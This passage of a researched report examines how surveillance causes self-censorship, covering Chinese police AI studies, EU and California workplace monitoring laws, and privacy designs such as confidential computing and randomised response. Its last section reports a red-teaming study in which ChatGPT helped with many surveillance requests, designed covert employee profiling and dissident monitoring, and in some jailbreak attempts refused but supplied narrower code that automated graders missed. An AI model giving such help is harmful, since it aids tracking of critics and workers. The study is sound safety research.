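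By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared. Xu suggests the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents they wanted, or people may have learned to hide. The second explanation would bring back the information problem, so Xu expects governments to publicise a few arrests as a warning and conceal most of their surveillance.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese police forces bought more facial recognition software in the three months after local unrest. To test whether the software reduced unrest, they used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day but not what the police bought earlier. Weather that usually encourages unrest had a weaker effect in places that owned more of the software.

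One standard deviation more police AI software reduced that effect by about a quarter, or by about half when the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about half. AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from the police software and not from those places being better run in general.

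The purchases also helped the companies that made the software. Firms whose first police contract followed unrest were producing about 49 per cent more software products within two years, many of them for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation in AI can reinforce each other, although they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

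Together, the two studies are good evidence that digital surveillance has strengthened the Chinese government's hold on the population. They are weaker evidence about self-censorship, because neither shows how many people stayed at home out of fear and how many were already in custody. They are also consistent with Yang's results, since cameras and ticket records can help the police find a person even if the government still can't tell what that person thinks.

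### When monitoring provokes people

Daymude and colleagues' model leaves out the fact that surveillance sometimes makes people angrier. White and Zimbardo, for example, found that it made their subjects quieter but less respectful of the government.

The model gives a rough idea of how strong such a reaction would have to be. In the first example in the table, raising surveillance from 0.3 to 0.9 moves the threshold for defiance from 0.54 to 0.68. Keeping the threshold at 0.54 would require people's boldness to rise by about 40 per cent, from 2 to about 2.8. Some experiments have found signs of resistance among some participants, but none has shown that monitoring makes a whole population that much bolder.

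Backlash may matter more when people act together. An authority that advertises its surveillance to frighten people also shows them what to protest against. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Dictator's Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices* describes how leaders who use technology to repress their opponents have to consider public anger and damage to their reputations.

In 2009 the Chinese government planned to introduce Green Dam Youth Escort, a program that would filter what people saw on their computers. In 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves images of the user's screen. The government and the company both postponed their plans after early and widespread opposition. Daymude and colleagues count these as successes for early resistance, but each product later returned in a modified form, so opponents had to decide whether to accept the changes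 or object again.

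## Laws that limit monitoring and its consequences

Early opposition delayed Green Dam and Recall, but few people will campaign against every new product that reads their messages. A law can set the same limit for all such products. It can stop an employer from recording what a worker writes, using software to draw conclusions about her, punishing her because of those conclusions, or keeping the monitoring secret.

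Most AI-specific rules are too new to have a track record. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI at work on 30 September 2026. The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, already bans some practices. However, lawmakers amended it in 2026 and postponed its duties for "high-risk" systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

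| Rule | What it limits | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work and in education | Inferences, and some uses of scores | 2 February 2025 |
| California AB 1331 | Monitoring in workplace bathrooms | 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1883 | Inferring emotions, collecting neural data | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 951 | Leaving AI's role out of mass-layoff notices | 1 January 2027 |
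| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal by software | 1 July 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk employment and education systems | Unsupervised or undisclosed use | 2 December 2027 |

SB 951 is about job losses and does not restrict monitoring.

### Limits on collecting data

AB 1331 bars employers from monitoring staff in a workplace bathroom without a court order. Employees may leave tracking devices outside, unless the law requires them to stay available during breaks. Employers can still record when someone enters and leaves. They can also require a badge inside, provided it records no audio or video and contains no AI.

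GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), a bill-tracking page, reproduces the law and summarizes a broader draft that covered break rooms and locker rooms and banned monitoring outside working hours. Workers are more likely to compare grievances in a break room than in a bathroom, so the final law protects much less speech than the draft would have.

The best evidence that limits on monitoring change behaviour comes from Bernstein's factory experiment, in which output rose once curtains hid workers from their managers. Those workers could see the curtains, but people can't see whether a legal ban on listening is being followed, so it will only make them more talkative if they have heard of it and think their employer obeys it.

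### Limits on what software may infer

The EU's AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The ban would therefore cover a headset that detects anger in a cashier's voice, but generally not software that rates the sentiment of her typed messages, even though such software might lead an employee to add cheerful remarks about her team.

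The European Commission's guidelines narrow the ban further. *AI at Work* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects that they allow emotion recognition for personal training if the results are not shared with HR and cannot affect the worker's career. An employer could therefore require this training, and the outside company providing it could report who had taken it. A worker who has to practise sales calls in front of an emotion detector may doubt that the results will stay private.

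California's AB 1883 covers more kinds of data. An employer may not use an AI surveillance tool for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) defines a surveillance tool to include anything that collects employees' communications. On a plain reading, the law would stop a company from scoring one employee's messages for anger, but perhaps not from calculating a department's average mood.

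The law also lets employers use surveillance tools "to ensure safety". A company could argue that it looks for angry employees to prevent violence, and a court would have to decide whether the safety clause overrides the ban.

Legislators removed a provision that mattered more for political speech. According to the version history in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), earlier drafts barred employers from using surveillance tools to infer whether workers were engaging in a "protected activity", which includes union organising. An employee talking to a union probably worries more about software detecting that than detecting her mood.

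The hiring experiments by Goergen and colleagues give some reason to expect legal limits on inference to work. People described themselves differently when the researchers changed their beliefs about what an algorithm valued. Similarly, a worker who believes that software is not allowed to rate her mood has less reason to fake a good one. This evidence is indirect because the researchers changed beliefs by giving people information and did not test a legal ban.

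### Limits on acting on a score

SB 947 applies when software helps an employer discipline or dismiss someone. Suppose a program flags the employee's complaint about her manager as "hostile" and recommends a formal warning. The company's duties depend on how heavily it relies on the program:

- If it relies *solely* on the program, it may not issue the warning.
- If it relies *primarily* on the program, a person must corroborate the result first. If that person cannot, or finds the result inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the company may not use it.
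- If it relies on the program less than that, the law requires neither corroboration nor a notice.

In the second case, the company must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on software and that a person checked the result. The notice must name someone she can contact, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the software used. If she challenges the warning and shows that the company used such a system, the company must prove that it followed the rules or did not primarily rely on the software.

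The check could be quite weak because, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the reviewer may corroborate the result with the same data that produced it. A conscientious reviewer would ask the employee what she meant, but a hurried one could just reread her message and agree that it sounds hostile.

In Schauer's terms, human review lowers the chance that a wrong flag leads to punishment. But the law's review rules cover only discipline and dismissal, and an employee may worry more about missing a promotion or getting worse shifts. Earlier drafts would also have given workers a copy of up to 12 months of their data and an express right to sue, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

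The law separately forbids using an automated system to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) calls this provision unique and broadly worded. The word "and" may narrow it considerably, since the provision, read literally, allows an employer to predict who will join a union as long as the employer does not then punish them. A draft described by Mondaq, a legal news site, would have banned predictive behaviour analysis altogether.

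Soldiers were more candid on a health checklist when it was anonymous, which shows that the consequences people expect affect how candid they are. The human check in SB 947 protects people far less than anonymity does, so it should have a smaller effect.

Europe's AI Act also bans rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A housing office that turned away tenants because of a score based on their political posts would break this rule. If an employer scored work messages and used the scores only at work, the setting would be the same, so a worker would have to show that the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate.

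Most AI used to hire, promote, dismiss or evaluate workers counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. So does AI that grades students, decides admissions or looks for cheating during tests. From December 2027, organisations using these systems must have competent people oversee them and must keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Safety software like Gaggle does not clearly fit the education category, so the school monitoring most likely to deter teenagers from creative writing may not be covered by these duties.

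European workers already have some protection from an older law. Union Syndicale's *Worker Protection Under The EU AI ACT* points to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions, such as dismissal, based solely on automated processing.

### Protection for workers who organise

American labour law has long recognised that the belief that someone is watching can silence people. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector workers who act together over pay and conditions, whether or not they have a union. The board that enforces it treats spying on their organising as illegal, and also forbids employers to create the *impression* of surveillance, for example by hinting that they know who went to a union meeting. Workers do not have to prove that anyone spied on them, so the rule is much more favourable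 to them than the Supreme Court's approach to government surveillance in *Laird*.

The Act would protect the employee's complaint about hours if she were speaking with or for her colleagues, but probably not if the grievance were hers alone. It does not cover supervisors, farm workers or government staff. It also barely addresses software that reads everyone's messages for another reason and happens to pick up talk of a union.

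In a 2022 memo, the board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed to close that gap by having the board presume that an employer had broken the law if its monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to keep a reasonable employee from organising. The acting general counsel withdrew the memo in February 2025. Penalties are also light. An employer that illegally dismisses an organiser usually has to reinstate her and pay her lost wages rather than a fine, and her colleagues may have given up organising by the time she returns.

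### Whether telling people about monitoring helps

*Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose AI* (Cawley, 2026) reports near-universal support among workers for making employers disclose AI monitoring. But disclosure can itself change how people behave. Telling applicants that AI would assess them made them present themselves as more analytical, and reminding Kazakhs that the government could see their online activity made more of them refuse to answer political questions.

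Keeping monitoring secret would prevent self-censorship only until the company disciplined someone because of what it found. After that, everyone would have to guess what else the company reads. Workers also can't challenge a mistake by software they don't know exists.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives, before using a high-risk system, that the workers will be subject to it. An employer could satisfy that wording with a notice that AI evaluates performance. Such a notice makes people think about being watched and leaves them to guess which behavior will score well. European data protection law separately requires employers to explain why they collect personal data, so a lawful notice should contain somewhat more.

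The version of AB 1221, a 2025 California bill, carried by the legislation-tracking site Legiplex would require employers to give 30 days' written notice before introducing a surveillance tool, including what data it would collect and for what purpose. SB 947 requires notice only after the company has decided to punish a worker, which is too late to affect what the worker was willing to say.

Employers could also tell workers which criteria the software uses, what limits apply to what it reads, and what can happen after it flags something. Publishing the criteria may not make people more candid. When Goergen and colleagues corrected participants' beliefs about algorithms, the correction changed how participants presented themselves but did not clearly stop them from putting on an act. If an employer announces that it rewards "constructive tone", more workers will adopt that tone, including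 some who are furious.

A clear limit, such as "The software does not read messages about pay, hours or managers", seems more promising than a list of criteria, because the employee doesn't have to work out whether her complaint is safe. But she still has to believe the promise. In Kazakhstan, an assurance that encryption would protect people's answers had no measurable effect.

Explaining the consequences of monitoring can also help. When people in Schlund and Zitek's sales scenario knew that the analysis was only for their own development, they no longer expected an algorithm to leave them less autonomy than a person would.

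The effect of this information also depends on what people believed beforehand. Suppose a complaint is worth 1 to the employee and losing her job would cost her 100. She should speak only if she thinks the risk of dismissal is below 1 per cent:

1 > *p* × 100, so *p* < 0.01

If a monitoring notice gives no figures, an employee might guess that her risk is 5 per cent and stay silent. If the company then publishes credible figures that put the risk at 0.1 per cent, she speaks. But a colleague who assumed that nobody read his messages might learn that his own risk was 3 per cent, and he would stop. Many chatbot users also underestimate their risk, because they don't know that police can subpoena their chats. Honest disclosure would probably make some of them more guarded, with good reason.

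Telling people the limits and consequences of monitoring will probably do more for free expression than telling them only that they are monitored, provided the limits are real and the consequences mild. This is an inference from experiments on other questions, none of which compared these kinds of notice. If a full and truthful notice would frighten people, the employer needs to change its rules, because rewording the notice won't help.

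### Proposals to limit government monitoring of social media

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to ban federally funded law enforcement agencies from buying or using AI to analyse the sentiment of whole populations' posts. Under the group's proposal, police could still follow a suspect's public posts. Tying the rule to funding would let Congress reach local police forces as well as federal agencies.

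The proposed ban addresses the fear that software is judging everyone's opinions, but it covers only one technique, so officials could still punish the same speech if they found it another way. It would have done less to protect the students and academics the government tried to deport, because AI was probably not the deciding factor in choosing them. It might also not cover the State Department, which revokes visas but is not mainly a law enforcement agency.

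In 2024 the U.S. House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate did not. The bill would have stopped agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain.

### What AI companies' terms can do

An AI company can refuse to let customers use its models for surveillance, even where the law allows it. In early 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested such a refusal. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

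When Anthropic refused to change its position, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break, and said it too ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

The argument over the word "lawful" mattered because American agencies can legally buy large amounts of data about people's movements and browsing. A language model could combine that data into a profile of almost anyone. A contract can forbid such profiling immediately, while Congress is still debating. A company can also build a limit into its product, as Anthropic did when it blocked managers from asking for reports on union organising.

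But the people under surveillance are not parties to the contract. They usually can't read it, enforce it or find out whether the customer has broken it, particularly if the work is classified. The company can change its terms under commercial or political pressure. An agency that dislikes the terms can choose another supplier, or download a model with openly available weights and run it on its own computers, where no supplier can see how the model is used. So even when the terms prevent some surveillance, they offer little reassurance to someone deciding whether to criticize the government online.

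### Cost, safety and enforcement

Employers' groups opposed several of California's laws. Xinhua reported that the state's Chamber of Commerce objected to the compliance costs and penalties in SB 947 and SB 951. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025, according to Crowell's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026).

The California Farm Bureau complained in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that AB 1883 severely restrains safety and management tools, such as those that monitor productivity or access to a worksite. That description fits the early drafts better than the final law, which bans only inferring emotions and collecting neural data. SB 947 would not stop a restaurant from dismissing a waiter whom software had caught stealing, as long as a manager checked the sales records first.

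Complaints about cost are more persuasive in Europe. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly postponed the requirements. Companies were also preparing to comply without the technical standards meant to show them how. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament. Postponing the requirements spares companies some wasted effort but leaves job applicants and students without the new protections for another 16 months.

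Enforcement in California may be weak. The civil penalty under SB 947 is $500 per violation, and under AB 1883 it is at most $500. If a company illegally tracked the emotions of 400 workers and each counted as one violation, it would owe up to $200,000, which a large employer could afford. Courts can add punitive damages in cases brought by the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor. By contrast, the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking one of its bans.

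A penalty also deters an employer only if someone discovers the violation. Legislators removed employees' express right to sue from AB 1883 and made enforcement by the Labor Commissioner optional instead of mandatory. The law does not require employers to tell workers which surveillance tools they use. According to Lansing, the coalition behind *Bossware Comes to California* is still asking for a right to this information, along with rights to correct data and appeal decisions. Without disclosure, a worker has no obvious way to find out that her employer is secretly rating her mood, or to know that she can relax once it has stopped.

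## System designs that could reduce self-censorship

Designers can build software that cannot pass on what a worker writes, so she doesn't have to rely on her employer to obey a law. But a design will change her behaviour only if she trusts it. In Kazakhstan, a promise of encryption did not make people measurably more willing to answer.

Karpa suggests two explanations. People may be loss averse about privacy, meaning that losing some affects them more than gaining the same amount. The promise of encryption may also have been too weak, because it differed less from the standard instructions than the surveillance reminder did. Karpa concludes that privacy technology cannot solve the problem of growing surveillance. The experiment does not support so broad a conclusion, because participants only read about encryption and could not check that anyone was using it. Karpa also cites research in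 which people spoke more freely on civic discussion platforms that disguised their voices.

Designs differ in how far anyone can check them without trusting the operator, meaning the company or agency that runs the system.

| Design | What the operator receives | Who can check the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | An answer that may be random | The person answering |
| Processing on the user's device | Nothing, unless the software sends it | Researchers who inspect the device |
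| Confidential computing with published code | Requests it cannot decrypt | Researchers who inspect the code |
| Reports only on large groups | Everything, though managers see only totals | Usually only the operator |
| A promise to delete | Everything, for a time | Usually only the operator |

Most people won't inspect code themselves and will depend on what researchers and journalists tell them, so a design that outsiders can check helps mainly by letting people rely on someone other than the operator.

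### Processing on the user's device

If the software that summarises an employee's messages runs on her own phone, the messages need not leave it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that users control their own devices and that researchers can inspect the hardware and software.

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) concludes that processing requests on a phone is feasible only in limited circumstances, because phones lack the computing power for some requests. Apple still sends its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning, to data centres, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026).

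Local processing protects people only if the results stay on the device. A program could read every message on an employee's laptop and send her manager a single word, "hostile". An employer that owns the laptop also chooses its software, so the employee has less reason to feel safe than she would on her own phone.

If a program keeps what it reads on the user's device, nobody else learns of an emergency. Such a program on a student's phone could respond to a message about suicide by showing a helpline number, but it could not alert a counsellor without giving up some of the privacy that made the student willing to write.

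### Confidential computing

A large model in a data centre normally has to process requests unencrypted. If the company running it says it keeps no record of them, researchers generally can't verify this, as Apple acknowledges. A software update might start logging requests by accident, or an engineer might copy users' data while fixing a fault.

*Confidential computing* uses special hardware to seal off the data being processed, even from the people who run the machine. The user's device makes sure it is dealing with such a machine through a process called *attestation*, which works roughly as follows:

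1. The company records a digital fingerprint of each version of its server software in a public log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.
2. The server's hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it.
3. The user's device compares the two, and sends nothing if they don't match.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it.

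Apple first built the system on its own chips and has since extended it to Google's data centres. WhatsApp uses a similar system for AI features such as summarising unread messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that another company, Cloudflare, keeps the log.

Both systems also make it hard to single out one person. A government that wanted to read an activist's requests might try to steer them to a server it had tampered with. Apple hides the sender's internet address by passing requests through a relay run by another company, and it leaves her identity out of the information used to choose a server. To be sure of reading her requests, the attacker would have to compromise much of the system, and someone would probably notice.

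Attestation shows which software a server is running, but someone still has to find out what that software does. An employer could publish code that forwards complaints to managers, and attestation would confirm that the server was running it. Apple promises to publish each version of its software within 90 days of logging it, so researchers may have to wait up to 90 days to examine a change. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, outsiders can audit Meta's programs but not its AI models or *system prompts*, the standing instructions a model receives. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), on an audit that Meta commissioned, notes that the log contains fingerprints of the prompts. An outsider could so tell that Meta had changed a prompt, but could not read the new one.

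Audits have also found serious mistakes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them severe. For example, the server loaded some settings after its hardware had taken the fingerprint, so a dishonest Meta employee could have made it run malicious code and still pass the check. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 problems completely and four partly, and chose to leave eight minor ones.

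In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* reported a flaw that undermined the privacy guarantees of Apple's system. An outside researcher had found it using test software that Apple provides for finding such flaws, and received $150,000. Such discoveries may make users nervous, but people outside the company might not have noticed the same flaw in an ordinary cloud service.

Some weaknesses are in the hardware. Meta says that when a task needs several of its current graphics processors, the connection between them is unencrypted, so someone with physical access might intercept users' data. It also says that the connection is very fast and that nobody currently sells equipment for tapping it. This is less reassuring about an intelligence agency, which could build its own equipment, than about an ordinary criminal.

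The public log also has to work. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that in May the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of Meta's log and found that 30 were still in their initial state and 10 had never been set up. This casts doubt on whether outsiders could check that Meta was unable to read people's chats, though it does not show that Meta could read them. Apple's service on Google's computers also began before all its protections were in place, and Apple planned to phase in the rest over the summer.

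### Deleting what people write

In May 2026 Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced Incognito Chat, which adds deletion to confidential computing. Meta says it can't read these conversations, doesn't save them, and makes messages disappear by default. Apple's servers go further than deleting files by encrypting stored data with random keys that are lost on every restart, so any data left behind is unreadable.

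Cox and colleagues found that a system's promise to forget a conversation can put people at ease even when the promise isn't strictly true. Actual deletion matters later, if a court or the police ask for the conversation. It doesn't remove copies that users make themselves, such as screenshots.

Deletion also destroys evidence that users might need. A BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline raises the concern that if a chatbot's advice contributed to someone's death, neither the family nor Meta could recover the conversation. OpenAI and Google have faced lawsuits over deaths. Letting users keep a copy that only they can open would preserve some of this evidence without giving the company an archive.

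WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, told the BBC that in these chats Meta AI would refuse requests that could seem harmful or illegal. It may therefore refuse the people who most need privacy. For example, a woman who asks about abortion in a place that restricts it could get no answer, even if the police cannot see her question.

### Reporting only on groups

An employer that wants to know whether its staff are overworked doesn't need to know who said so. Its software could report averages only for groups above a minimum size, such as ten people.

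A manager can sometimes undo this protection by subtraction. Suppose 11 people rate their satisfaction at an average of 6.8 out of 10. Ana then moves to another department, and the remaining ten average 7.1. If nobody else has changed their rating, Ana's was

11 × 6.8 − 10 × 7.1 = 3.8

The rule also fails when everyone agrees. If all ten members of a group say their workplace is unsafe, the manager knows what each of them said.

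A higher minimum makes both problems less likely but hides more small teams. A team of six with an abusive manager would never appear in a report, however unhappy they were. The software also still reads everyone's messages, so employees have to trust that their company will not lower the minimum or look at the underlying data.

One way to prevent subtraction, called *differential privacy*, is to add small random errors to the published figures so that no one person's data noticeably changes them. The errors can also be added to each answer before it reaches the employer.

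### Randomised response

The statistician Stanley Warner published the first version of randomized response in 1965. Suppose a company asks 1,000 employees whether they agree with the statement "I have kept quiet about a safety problem". Each employee privately tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the employee tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth.

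Suppose 10 per cent truly agree. About 500 people answer truthfully, and 50 of them say yes. The other 500 answer at random, and 250 of them say yes. In total, 30 per cent say yes:

share saying yes = ½ × true share + ½ × ½ = 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30

The company sees only the 30 per cent, but it can work backwards:

true share = 2 × share saying yes − ½ = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

It learns much less about any individual. Of the 100 people who truly agree, about 75 say yes, 50 because they answered truthfully and 25 because of the second toss. So the chance that someone who said yes truly agrees is

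75 ÷ 300 = 25 per cent

An employee can see for herself why this protects her. She doesn't need to trust the company's encryption or promises, as long as she tosses a real coin rather than one simulated by the company's software.

The protection is only partial. Her "yes" raises the chance that she agrees from 10 to 25 per cent, which might be enough for a suspicious manager. If half the staff agreed, her "yes" would raise it from 50 to 75 per cent. Asking the same question every week, with new coin tosses, would gradually expose people, because those who agree say yes three times as often as those who don't. An employee can prevent this by repeating her first answer each time.

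The estimate is also less precise. With 1,000 employees, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with about 2 if everyone answered directly and honestly. The company would need about nine times as many people to match the precision of direct answers. The calculation also assumes that people answer as the coin directs, but an employee who has never hidden a safety problem may be unwilling to say that she has.

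The biggest drawback for safety is that the company can't follow up. It learns that about 100 people know of a problem, but not what the problem is or whom to ask. It would still need a confidential way for them to report the details, though the directors would at least know from a figure of 10 per cent that they had something to look for.

### Feedback, review and appeal

Designers can also change what happens after software judges someone. Schlund and Zitek give the example of a smartwatch that counts steps but misses a bicycle ride. Someone using the watch for her own fitness can ignore the error, but if her insurer uses the count to set her premium, she may feel she has to walk instead. Their telephone-sales experiment supports this, because the algorithm's disadvantage disappeared when its purpose was only to help people improve.

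Confidential computing could let software give such feedback without informing anyone else. Some models in Meta's system classify what users write, and Meta says it has hidden even the amount of data passing to and from them, because someone might use it to guess the result. An employer's software could use the same technique to warn an employee privately that her message sounds threatening. But Penney's theory suggests that even a private warning could make her soften a legitimate complaint.

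In a partial test of human review, job applicants tailored their answers to AI less when they expected a person to make the final decision. But a reviewer has to read what the employee wrote, so human review conflicts with designs that prevent anyone from reading employees' messages. One compromise would be to let a reviewer read a message only if the employee chooses to release it to contest the software's verdict.

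An appeal can correct mistakes that a reviewer misses. Suppose reviewers wrongly uphold 100 flags in a year and appeals overturn 60 of them. Forty people are then wrongly punished instead of 100, but the 60 who won still had to defend themselves. An employee who dreads that process may keep quiet even if she expects to win.

Organisations could also publish the threshold at which their software raises an alert. Suppose a school's software detects 45 of 50 genuine threats at a threshold of 0.6 and wrongly flags 1,000 other documents. At 0.9, it detects 35 threats and wrongly flags 100 documents. Raising the threshold would therefore wrongly flag 900 fewer documents but miss ten more threats. Parents and students can argue about that choice only if the school tells them about it.

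A published alert threshold of 0.9 would mean little to a student who wants to know whether her horror story will get her called to the office. Examples of writing that does and doesn't trigger alerts would help her more, as would a record of how many past alerts were false. The same examples could help someone who is planning violence avoid detection, so a school might reasonably publish them for fiction and homework but not for threats. No experiment seems to have tested whether appeals or published thresholds make people more candid.

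### Whether AI models should refuse to help track dissent

All these designs depend on an operator that wants to protect people. An employer or government that wants to find its critics may ask an AI model to help build tools for finding them. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) tested such requests on ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded requests.

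Some of the answers were directly relevant to self-censorship. In one, ChatGPT specified a product that would secretly profile employees and estimate how likely each was to make a formal complaint. In another, it described a system that would monitor journalists and activists and recommend daily what to do about each person it flagged.

Hussain and Vincent chose the 55 requests to explore what ChatGPT might produce, not to represent what people usually ask, so 33 out of 55 is not a failure rate. Some of the requests were close to ordinary technical work, such as planning a network of security cameras. One person judged all the answers, though two AI models that also judged them agreed with her in at least 84 per cent of cases.

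ChatGPT sometimes helped with a request even as it refused it. When asked about an AI tool for suppressing protests, it declined to give instructions for identifying dissidents, then described how such a system would identify them. In four other cases, all attempts to get around its safeguards, it refused but provided code for a narrower version of the request. Two standard automated graders gave these four answers low scores for harm, so a company that relied on such graders could overlook the problem.

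The strongest objection to refusing is that the same knowledge has good uses. Banks analyse patterns of communication to detect fraud, and facial recognition unlocks phones. Journalists use investigative techniques that a stalker could also use. An activist may want to know how a government tracks protesters so that she can avoid being tracked, and a model that refused to discuss the subject would leave her knowing less about it than the police do.

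Refusals may also do little to hinder a capable state. Hussain and Vincent accept that much of the information is available elsewhere and that a skilled engineer could probably manage without ChatGPT. They think ChatGPT helps mainly by gathering scattered information and adapting it to the user's needs, which would matter more to a small employer or a poorly equipped police force. They did not compare ChatGPT with a web search, so the size of this advantage is unknown. A government can also download an open model and train it not to refuse.

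A sensible policy on surveillance requests would depend more on the purpose of a request than on the technology. A model can explain how facial recognition works, but should decline to write software for identifying people at an opposition rally or predicting which employees will complain. Users can hide their purpose, so this policy would stop only some misuse. But it would inconvenience legitimate users only slightly, and would make a surveillance tool harder to build for people who lack the skill to build one alone.

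Companies can also ban users who misuse their models. In February 2025, according to Hussain and Vincent, OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media. A company can't do this if its system keeps it from seeing what users ask, so the privacy that protects dissidents would also protect people building tools to find them. The model in such a system can still refuse a request without reporting it to anyone.
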